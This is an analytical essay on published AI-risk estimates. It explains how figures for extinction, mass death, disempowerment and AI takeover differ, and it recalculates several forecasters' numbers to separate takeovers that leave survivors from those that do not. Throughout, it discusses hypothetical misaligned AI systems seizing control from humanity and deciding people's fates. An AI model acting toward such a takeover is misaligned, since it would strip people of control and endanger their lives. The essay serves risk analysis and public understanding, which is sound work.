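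Greenblatt comes closest to making such a division, though in words rather than numbers. He expects some humans to be alive in the normal sense after most takeovers. He thinks few outcomes involve uploading people without their consent, because once an AI is secure, keeping people in their bodies would delay it only slightly more than scanning them. He does consider it relevant that an AI might round people up into shelters.

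Another participant in the discussion of his notes found this too specific. He thought an AI that was only slightly nice, or that expected to sell humans later, was much more likely to store people digitally than to keep them exactly as they are. Greenblatt answered that a fairly natural way to respect people who regard uploading as death is not to upload them unless there is no better option. He agreed that pausing an upload and never restarting it counts as a death. But he expects an AI to run some uploads if it has any motive to, because this would take very few of its resources.

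## What published risk figures count as catastrophe

All the survival estimates above assume that a takeover has happened. Most publicly quoted risk figures do not, and they measure different events. Some give the chance that every human dies, and others the chance that humans lose control or that most of the future's potential is lost. Someone who expects humans to survive without control would give a low number for extinction and a high one for the other outcomes. All these figures are personal judgements or averages of them.

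### Extinction alone

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly supported him. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. A short summary above the article instead says "this decade", which had at most a little over four years left.

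Hubinger's figure leaves out every outcome with survivors, so his probability of AI catastrophe in general must be at least that high. He might think a takeover is only slightly more likely than extinction, or several times as likely.

Other researchers have given extinction figures that are hard to compare with his. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and named no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To illustrate with invented figures, if he thought such measures had a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 40%.

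News reports can also present a statement about control as one about extinction. In the same week, under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could survive such a loss of control, and Christiano has argued since 2023 that many might.

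### Mass death, asked separately

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions) answered separate questions about extinction and catastrophe. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The medians for an AI catastrophe were 12% and 2.13%, so both groups thought that such a catastrophe would usually leave survivors. The answers do not show who would be in charge afterwards, because an AI-assisted war between countries would count as a catastrophe just as a takeover would.

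IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result as near 3%, which is the specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that. Individual answers varied far more: a reader who went through them found that the middle 90% ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who answered exactly zero.

The institute later covered a wider range of bad outcomes. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss the subject at length. Their main question was about existential catastrophe before 2100, which included extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The worried group ended with a median of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%.

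This definition draws an unusual line between forms of disempowered survival. A zoo of 8,000 people would count as a catastrophe if it lasted long enough, but eight billion people living comfortably on an Earth allotted to them by AIs would not. The participants also considered a looser class of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including large falls in population or human wellbeing. The two groups' medians for this class were much closer, at about 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI would go badly was about how soon and in what way it would.

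Journalists sometimes conflate the thresholds. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article opens with the question of whether AI will kill everyone. Its best evidence is a set of polls by the same institute, but the poll question it cites is about a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

Some studies use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. Examples of catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is one person in 8,000, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so these results provide almost no information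 about takeover.

### The question put to AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Its main question about catastrophe is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents give a single probability covering both outcomes.

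*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Among the 1,321 who answered the main version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey round in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%.

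The doubling of the median is probably less dramatic than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few respondents moving from 5% to 10% can double the median, and the mean rose by only about two points.

#### How much the wording changes

The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" leaves respondents to decide which kinds of survival are as bad as extinction. Permanent slavery would presumably qualify. In Nesov's baseline, humanity lives well but never gets more than a small fraction of the reachable universe, which is permanent, but many people would not call it severe. Two researchers who expect the same outcomes could therefore answer 5% and 50% because they interpret the phrase differently.

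The question also allows any cause that works through AI, including people who use it as a weapon. A second version in 2023 limited the cause to human inability to control future AI systems. Its median was 10%, twice that of the general version, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that contains it. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result shows that wording and sampling can move the median by as much as it changed between 2023 and 2024.

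A separate question in the 2023 survey asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines came to outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the result that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Disempowerment counts here only if the respondent thinks it extremely bad. A reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* observed that different answers from the survey would be consistent if some people believe severe disempowerment is good. He later realised that he had misread which questions were at issue, and that a 100-year limit in one version explained some of the difference. But his observation still applies to any comparison between a question about control and one about how good the outcome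 is.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general version of the question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among researchers. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers. The human respondents weren't asked this follow-up question, so nobody knows how much of their probability they assigned to takeover. The models' answers can't be used to estimate that share. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating what people have written.

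#### Who answered

A commenter on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, was sceptical of a survey to which only 15% of those invited had responded, because researchers who were not worried about AI might not have opened it. The response rate in the fourth round was lower still, about 10% of nearly 20,000 invitations. If the people who replied averaged 18% and those who did not would have averaged 5% (an invented figure), the average for everyone invited would be

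0.10 × 18% + 0.90 × 5% ≈ 6.3%

Nobody has measured the views of people who did not reply, so the true correction could be close to zero. The choice of whom to invite may also bias the results. Portfolio reports the survey team's view that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws on.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also includes the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Even if the methods are sound, publishing machine learning research at a major conference gives little reason to think someone can predict what would happen after a takeover.

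Experts would probably still disagree if they all answered the same question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power.

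### The survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common, but nine people gave 70% or more.

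The question does not mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about and said that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Unlike the AI Impacts wording, the question does not require disempowerment to be severe.

Respondents' comments show how differently they understood disempowerment:

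- One would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were no longer around.
- Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. Deliberately handing over to a successor species that kept many human values would not qualify, even if AIs were then making the decisions.
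- A third put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which he or she thought might not make the future bad.
- The respondent who mentioned nuclear war found disempowerment hard to define at all, and wondered how far most people control what they spend their time on even today.

The third respondent would have given a single-digit figure if asked about extinction alone. The first might have given a low answer even while expecting biological humans to disappear. The median of 25% therefore combines answers about several different events, and the extinction share cannot be recovered from it.

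The disempowerment estimates may also include seizures of power by people. When the organisers asked which risks deserved more resources, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more for takeovers by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, while opinion leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI. Those answers partly reflect which problems people consider neglected. But some respondents may well have been thinking of a human dictatorship when they estimated the risk of disempowerment, though Bales would say that humanity keeps its influence under a human dictator.

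#### Objections to the guest list

The published results described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. One commenter objected that the organisers had chosen people who already held similar beliefs, representing perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. Widely read memos at the event had also drawn attention to the risk of human takeover, so he thought the survey mostly amplified existing voices. An organiser agreed about the selection but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many people had probably answered before reading them.

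Another critic listed five schools of thought, including the one around MIRI and the campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The critic was more concerned that such a large gathering mixes a few original thinkers with many people who aren't really leaders.

People also enter this work because they are concerned about AI. Someone who thinks AI poses little danger, or that powerful AI is very far off, is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety. A third commenter added that people who worry about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists, and would not come to a summit on existential security.

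*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It surveyed the audience at a talk at Harvard University, using nearly the same question as AI Impacts. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, but also to a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, to answers given in ranges, and to more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The Summit figure lies between the two, roughly as one would expect from people who already consider the subject worth their time.

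### Takeover and lost potential

Few published figures are for takeover itself. In a 2026 discussion, Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris put the probability of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Readers can combine such a figure directly with an estimate of what follows a takeover, which they can't do with the answer to a combined question.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) comes close, because its argument passes through disempowerment. Carlsmith, a philosopher, broke the risk by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

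1. Building highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation becomes possible and affordable: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
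5. The problem grows until roughly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product of all six is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. None of his premises depends on how many people die. Extinction is one way humanity could be permanently disempowered, but the figure would be the same if everyone lived. The sixth and last premise concerns only whether losing control would be bad enough to count as a catastrophe, and he was nearly sure it would. Barnett, who thinks humans could live well on a small share of income, might accept a much higher figure for the fifth premise and a far lower one for the sixth.

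In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next century at one in ten. He counts humanity's lost potential rather than deaths, so this estimate includes futures with survivors, such as people living under a regime they can never escape.

The broadest wording appears in a 2021 survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues. One question, listed in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, asked for the chance that too little technical safety research would leave the future worth "drastically less" than it might have been. By this standard, a world of billions of contented people could be a disaster if something far better had been possible. Forty-four people replied, and their median answer was about 20%. A reader commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was surprised that the results were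 roughly fourth highest among some 15 earlier estimates, because most of the earlier estimates came from people in much the same field.

Company heads and well-known scientists usually speak more loosely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10–25% chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Either phrase could include outcomes in which nobody dies or AI is not in control.

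### Two figures called p(doom)

People often call any of these numbers a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The table sorts the main ones by the event they measure. The median comes before the mean where a survey gives both.

| Source | Figure | Event | Horizon | Does disempowered survival count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction from AI | Ten years | No |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 3% (AI specialists); 0.38% (superforecasters) | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans | 2100 | Only if fewer than 5,000 are left |
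| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 12%; 2.13% | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Only if that many die |
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | 5%; 16.2% | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | If it is "similarly" severe |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | 10%; 18.3% | The same | None | If it is "similarly" severe |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25%; 34% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Yes, but readings differ |
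| Shlegeris, 2026 | About 35% | AI takeover | Ten years | Yes |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | 2070 for the 5% | Nearly always |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | A century | If most potential is lost |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" | None | Unclear |

Hubinger and Ord both give a figure of 10%, but Hubinger's is a minimum, counts only extinction, and covers a period a tenth as long. Someone who agreed with Greenblatt that a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone could accept Ord's figure and still think Hubinger's several times too high.

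The same person can also give several figures. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, including deaths from takeover, war and other causes. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years. An interviewer could truthfully report his p(doom) as 20% or 46%, depending on which of these outcomes "doom" was taken to mean.

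## Published figures recalculated with survivors counted separately

Anyone who gives both a probability of AI takeover and an extinction share also implicitly forecasts the chance of a takeover with survivors. Multiplying the two gives the chance of extinction through takeover, and the rest of the takeover probability is the chance of a takeover that leaves survivors. Multiplying the takeover probability by expected fatalities gives the chance that a randomly chosen person dies because of a takeover. These results are personal judgements because the inputs are.

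### Christiano's four headline numbers

Christiano published his 2023 figures largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. His 22% for a takeover combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that smarter systems built by those AIs do so later. He thinks most humans die in half of these takeovers, which gives 11%. He adds a 9% chance that most humans die without a takeover, for instance in a more destructive war, either as a direct result of AI or during the rapid change that follows. A further 15% covers other ways of irreversibly spoiling the future, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or humanity driving itself crazy.

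| Outcome | Most humans die | Most humans survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| War, terrorism and similar causes, without a takeover | 9% | – | 9% |
| Other irreversible mistakes | – | 15% | 15% |
| All irreversibly spoiled futures | 20% | 26% | 46% |

This gives headline figures of 11%, 20%, 22% and 46%. Most people are still alive in more than half of the futures Christiano considers spoiled.

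None of the four numbers is a probability of extinction. Christiano said "most" meant more than half of all people, so the 11% includes takeovers that leave billions alive. His probability for extinction through takeover could be anything up to 11%, and his probability for a takeover with at least some survivors is between 11% and 22%. If 25% of takeovers ended in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, these would be 5.5% and 16.5%, but the figures would combine two people's judgements.

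The 9% is also ambiguous. In one place Christiano called it the chance that most humans die, and in another the chance of extinction. When a reader asked, he said he had assumed the two were about equally likely and wasn't sure exactly what he thought. If a war killed 60% of people and the rest rebuilt civilisation, the future might not be irreversibly spoiled, in which case his total would be somewhat below 46%.

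The other 54% also includes some bad futures. A commenter gave the example of an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years before humanity gets another chance, which would be dreadful but not irreversible. A takeover with survivors raises the same problem, because the splitting rule establishes only that humans survive, not whether they ever regain control.

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days, so differences of a few percentage points in the calculations here are meaningless. He said that only the 15% estimate was related to his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

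### Other forecasts with both parts

A commenter on Christiano's post offered a similar forecast with a large allowance for ignorance. It reserves 33% for futures that fit none of the commenter's categories. The other totals match if 10% of what remains is catastrophic misuse and, in the rest, there is a 40% chance that AI takes over before anyone solves alignment:

P(takeover) = 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 0.24

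In about half of these takeovers, the commenter pictures many humans living fairly reasonable lives. The other half adds 12 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and misuse adds about seven. The total of 19% is within the commenter's own estimate of 15–20% for everyone dying. But nobody can split the reserved third of the probability between extinction and survival. If all of it were extinction, the chance of extinction would be above 50%.

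Because Shlegeris mostly agrees with Greenblatt's estimates, a reader can apply the 25% extinction share to his 35% for a takeover within ten years:

extinction through takeover = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

takeover with survivors = 0.35 × 0.75 ≈ 26%

Expected fatalities of 50% would give each person now alive a 17.5% chance of dying because of a takeover in that decade.

Shlegeris's estimate covers takeovers within ten years, while Greenblatt's counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover. The 9% therefore includes extinctions after the ten years, and it should not be compared directly with Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Some individual deaths would also come after the ten years. If a takeover were equally likely in each year and all the deaths came three years after it (both assumptions are invented), only takeovers in the first seven years would kill anyone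 within the decade. A person's chance of dying in that time would then be about 12%.

Nesov gives a 95% chance of takeover if someone builds superintelligence soon. He estimates that 10–30% of takeovers would end in extinction, which implies a 10–29% chance of extinction and a 67–86% chance of survival without control, both conditional on superintelligence arriving soon. Someone who gave that condition a 40% chance (an invented figure) would multiply both ranges by 0.4, giving 4–11% for extinction and 27–34% for survival without control. They would still have to add the risk from superintelligence that arrives later.

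Levin gives only part of the information needed to apply the rule, because his 29% covers a human zoo as well as extinction. His numbers appear to put the chance of a takeover at 37%. If so, extinction is at most 29% and takeover with survivors is at least 8%.

| Forecaster | Takeover | Extinction through takeover | Takeover with survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | At most 11% | 11–22% |
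| Shlegeris, 2026, with Greenblatt's extinction share | 35% within ten years | 9% | 26% |
| Nesov, if superintelligence comes soon | 95% | 10–29% | 67–86% |
| Levin, 2026 (inferred) | 37% | At most 29% | At least 8% |

Nesov considers a takeover far more likely than Levin does, but the two could give the same probability of extinction. Anyone who asked them only about extinction would then miss their main disagreement.

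### One takeover risk, four extinction shares

The table shows how a takeover risk of 25% splits under different extinction shares. Its last column gives the takeover risk implied by a 10% chance of extinction through takeover.

| Extinction share | Extinction, if takeover risk is 25% | Takeover with survivors, if takeover risk is 25% | Takeover risk, if extinction through takeover is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
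| 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 100% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 18.75% | 40% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 95% | 23.75% | 1.25% | 10.5% |

People who give the same probability of takeover could thus differ almost tenfold on the probability of extinction. Someone who gives 10% for extinction might think a takeover is certain or only about 10% likely. Anyone who quotes a single number should therefore say which event it refers to, and preferably also give the share of takeovers they expect to end in extinction.

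A reader can apply one author's estimate of the share of takeovers that end in extinction to another author's takeover risk, if they treat the result as their own forecast. Carlsmith's first five premises give about a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070. Greenblatt's share would divide this into roughly 1.4% for extinction and 4% for disempowerment with survivors. Carlsmith did not make that forecast, and he might think the disempowerments he had in mind are deadlier or less deadly than Greenblatt's takeovers.

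A very low extinction figure is especially hard to interpret by itself. In one online discussion, a commenter understood Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, to believe that there was about a one-in-a-million chance of misaligned AI killing everyone by 2032. The commenter asked why. Achiam might think that sufficiently advanced AI would not exist by then, that misalignment would never be bad enough to cause a takeover, or that a takeover was plausible but would leave survivors. Under the last explanation, a 10% takeover risk would mean that only one takeover in 100,000 killed everyone. The commenter preferred to ask about the chance of a "violent" takeover, in which many people die or are harmed. That estimate would depend less on whether a few people survived.

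### Why the median of a combined question does not split

Multiplying a survey's median for extinction or disempowerment by 25% does not give the experts' estimate of extinction, even if every respondent understands the question in the same way and has only AI takeover in mind.

The table below uses five invented respondents whose combined answers are 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 80%. Their median is 25% and their mean is 34%, the same as in the 2026 Summit survey. In the first pattern, the two least worried respondents assign their whole percentage to extinction, and the other three assign 90% of theirs to disempowered survival. In the second, the two most worried respondents assign their whole percentage to extinction, and the other three assign most of theirs to disempowered survival. Each cell gives the figure for extinction, then the figure for disempowered survival.

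| Combined answer | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5%; 0% | 0.5%; 4.5% |
| 10% | 10%; 0% | 1%; 9% |
| 25% | 2.5%; 22.5% | 2.5%; 22.5% |
| 50% | 5%; 45% | 50%; 0% |
| 80% | 8%; 72% | 80%; 0% |
| **Median: 25%** | 5%; 22.5% | 2.5%; 4.5% |
| **Mean: 34%** | 6.1%; 27.9% | 26.8%; 7.2% |

The medians for the separate questions do not sum to the combined median. In the second pattern they sum to 7%, far below the combined median of 25%, because the median respondent is a different person for each question.

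The mean probabilities of extinction and of survival without control add up to the combined mean, but the combined mean isn't enough to work out either one. The average extinction share is 46% in both patterns, yet the mean probability of extinction is 6.1% in one and 26.8% in the other. Multiplying the combined mean of 34% by 46% gives about 16%, which is wrong for both. This method works only if respondents' extinction shares are uncorrelated with their combined probabilities. A survey would have to ask each respondent for both probabilities and calculate the split person by person.

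Figures from real surveys are harder to split than those in this example, because respondents disagree about what disempowerment means and their estimates also cover causes other than takeover.

### Whether the split should change decisions

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about deaths should rarely change what anyone does. His examples in the Redwood Research notes are raising the share of people who die in a takeover from 25% to 90%, or the chance that it kills everyone from 10% to 90%. Christiano wrote in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that the probability of billions of deaths is unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Levin and Nesov, whose estimates differ widely, agree that the distinction should change few decisions.

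Christiano guessed that the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build would be about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it, compared with his actual estimate of 15%, though he warned that it isn't entirely clear what "no effort" would mean. On these figures, if half of takeovers kill most people, efforts to prevent takeover reduce the chance of mass death through takeover by 17.5 percentage points. If only one in ten does, they still reduce it by 3.5 points, which is a very large benefit by the standards of ordinary safety policy.

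In the discussion of kindness with Soares, Christiano claimed that a 50% chance of everyone dying is practically as alarming as a 95% chance. Another participant objected that 95% should be almost twice as alarming. Christiano replied that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying seemed to him about 70% as alarming as losing control with a 90% chance of dying. He thought such differences mattered little compared with whether people believe any of this could happen.

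His 70% shows how much he minds losing control. Suppose that certain death has a badness of 1, that losing control has a badness of *x*, and that the two simply add:

(*x* + 0.5) / (*x* + 0.9) = 0.7

This makes *x* about 0.43, so losing control would be nearly half as bad as certain death. For someone who did not mind losing control at all, the first prospect would be 56% as alarming as the second. Christiano gave the number casually, and he may not think about the two losses this way.

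A third participant compared the question to flooding. Someone whose house has a 30% chance of flooding this week will take much the same precautions as someone whose house has an 80% chance. The argument works well for deciding whether to take a threat seriously, but less well when each precaution is expensive or when two precautions must be funded from the same budget.

Counting survivors separately matters more when choosing between measures that prevent takeover and measures that help people survive one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of takeover is 25% and a takeover would be expected to kill 50% of people. One programme would reduce the risk of takeover to 21%. Another would only reduce the expected death toll, to 40%, perhaps by protecting people from engineered plagues. The first lowers each person's chance of dying by 2 percentage points and the second by 2.5. Someone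 concerned only with deaths should choose the second, but someone who also cares who controls the future would probably choose the first.

Separating out extinction can also make its probability look too small to justify action. Freitas-Groff's starting probabilities for human extinction through AI by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six. He argues from his historical comparisons that concern about AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging, in which an extremely small chance of an enormous loss dominates a decision. That is debatable at the low end of his range, but the extinction figures in the table of forecasters would remain far above one in 10,000 unless the extinction share were tiny.

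### What people should say in public

Counting survivors separately would affect what someone can honestly tell the public, even if it changed no policy. Shulman objected to Soares that most people care mainly about whether they are killed, so a claim that death is nearly certain has to be accurate. Soares replied that many people do say they care mainly about themselves and their families having pleasant lives, but he guessed that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken.

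Despite that reply, warnings still need to be accurate. A person who might come to care about distant galaxies after long reflection still has to decide now how frightened to be, and will take a warning of death literally. Soares can reasonably say that he does expect people to die, in which case his warning is honest even if his estimate is too high. The objection is stronger against someone who privately expects half of humanity to survive but says "everyone" will die because it is more persuasive.

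Greenblatt considers a takeover obviously terrible whether or not it kills literally everyone, and he hoped that nobody's concern about AI would depend on that question. Another commenter thought the basic argument about killing was worth repeating because many people who might otherwise join the effort get stuck on it. Both could be right, since someone who pictures a comfortable retirement under AI rule might need a prediction of extinction to become concerned, even if people who already find losing control obviously terrible don't.

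The participant who challenged Christiano worried that people told of a 50% chance of death and of AI systems with a trace of kindness might assume that the other half of futures were small utopias. They might then prefer those futures to a long halt in AI development, during which they would probably die of old age. The participant suggested that "misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care at all" might be a reasonable simplification for many audiences. Christiano answered that he objected to the statement because it was wrong, not because it was too alarming. The participant later regretted bringing up simplification, but still wanted people to hear how bad survival could be, since an AI with a slight regard for weak creatures might also slightly enjoy exercising power over them or watching its enemies suffer.

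#### Two descriptions of the same forecast

Nesov is concerned that people can make the same forecast sound reassuring or hopeless. At the middle of his range, a 20% extinction share with a 95% chance of takeover, someone could say that humanity has an 81% chance of not being wiped out by a takeover, or that it has a 95% chance of dying out or being confined forever to a trivial share of the universe. Both figures include the 76% chance of disempowered survival, which is counted as a good outcome in the first and a bad one in the second.

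He therefore thinks a low probability of doom is often mistaken for a low probability of existential catastrophe. A 20% p(doom) is compatible with a 90–98% chance that humanity permanently loses most of its potential. His example is Ben Mann of Anthropic, who in a 2025 interview put his "x-risk" at 0–10%. If Mann meant extinction, he may still expect AI systems to take nearly everything. If he meant existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, his forecast was unusually optimistic. The reverse confusion can also arise when someone announces a very high p(doom) but puts the probability of extinction at only about 50%.

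Nesov suggests imagining that permanent disempowerment is impossible. Anyone who expected humanity to survive would then have to argue that it would keep a large share of the universe, and anyone who doubted that AIs would share it would have to predict extinction. People who avoid both conclusions may find that they rely heavily on permanent disempowerment as a middle outcome. For ordinary discussion, he recommends that they say how likely they think permanent disempowerment is, rather than giving only one number for doom.

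Some readers objected to counting lost potential as catastrophe. One argued that "existential" in ordinary English refers to whether something goes on existing, so an existential war threatens a country with destruction, not with a missed chance to expand. The reader added that most people compare the future with the present, and would find a violent death incomparably worse than failing to get galaxies they have never had. Nesov replied that humanity is the only intelligent species known to be able to use those galaxies, so giving them up would be a real loss.

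Another reader would compare the future with recent history and call it extremely poor if its total value is no more than 1,000 times that of the happiest billion human lives in 2024. A thousand captives on a space station would fall far below this threshold unless the group survived for an immensely long time. A contented civilisation with a galaxy to itself would almost certainly exceed it, though Nesov would still call its situation permanent disempowerment. The threshold separates the small, miserable and short-lived forms of survival from the vast ones, which an extinction share alone cannot do.

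### How the answer depends on what people value

Most of the disagreement about whether to separate survivors comes down to how much weight someone gives to people now alive and how much to the long future. Let *a* be the weight on people now alive, *F* the fraction of them who die, and *k* the fraction of the long future's value that a takeover destroys. Then:

loss from a takeover = *a* × *F* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

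The table uses Greenblatt's comparison between 25% and 90% of people dying. It assumes that a takeover destroys all the value of the long future (*k* = 1) and that survivors lose nothing they care about for themselves.

| Weight on people now alive | Loss if 25% die | Loss if 90% die | Second loss divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 92.5% | 99% | 1.07 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 95% | 1.5 |
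| 100% | 25% | 90% | 3.6 |

Greenblatt is right that the number of survivors makes little difference to someone who gives most of the weight to the long future. But for someone concerned only with people now alive, the deadlier takeover is 3.6 times as bad.

The assumption about *k* matters as much as the weights. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that a consistent utilitarian who cares about the long future should give moral weight to both artificial and human minds, and so has no built-in reason to prefer a future dominated by biological humans. If an AI civilisation would be just as valuable, *k* is zero and the formula counts only the deaths as a loss. The deadlier takeover is then 3.6 times as bad for everyone who gives any weight to people now alive. The post accepts that extinction would be a disaster for people now alive even if equally valuable minds replaced humanity. One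 commenter on Nesov's argument similarly thought that AI systems would probably look after the universe better than people, and so worried about doom but not about lost potential.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people alive today and the long-term future both matter, and that backing off from building superintelligence for the foreseeable future serves both. Given their estimates, this is hard to dispute, because someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would expect no benefit from getting it sooner.

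At lower extinction shares, the two aims can conflict. For example, someone might care only about their own survival and not mind living under AI control. They expect a 30% chance of takeover if companies build superintelligence now and 15% if they wait ten years, and they have a 10% chance of dying from something else during the wait. They also expect superintelligence without a takeover to give them a very long life. These figures are invented.

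| Expected fatalities in a takeover | Chance of surviving if companies build now | Chance of surviving if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 85% | 0.90 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.50) ≈ 83% |
| 90% | 1 − 0.30 × 0.90 = 73% | 0.90 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.90) ≈ 78% |

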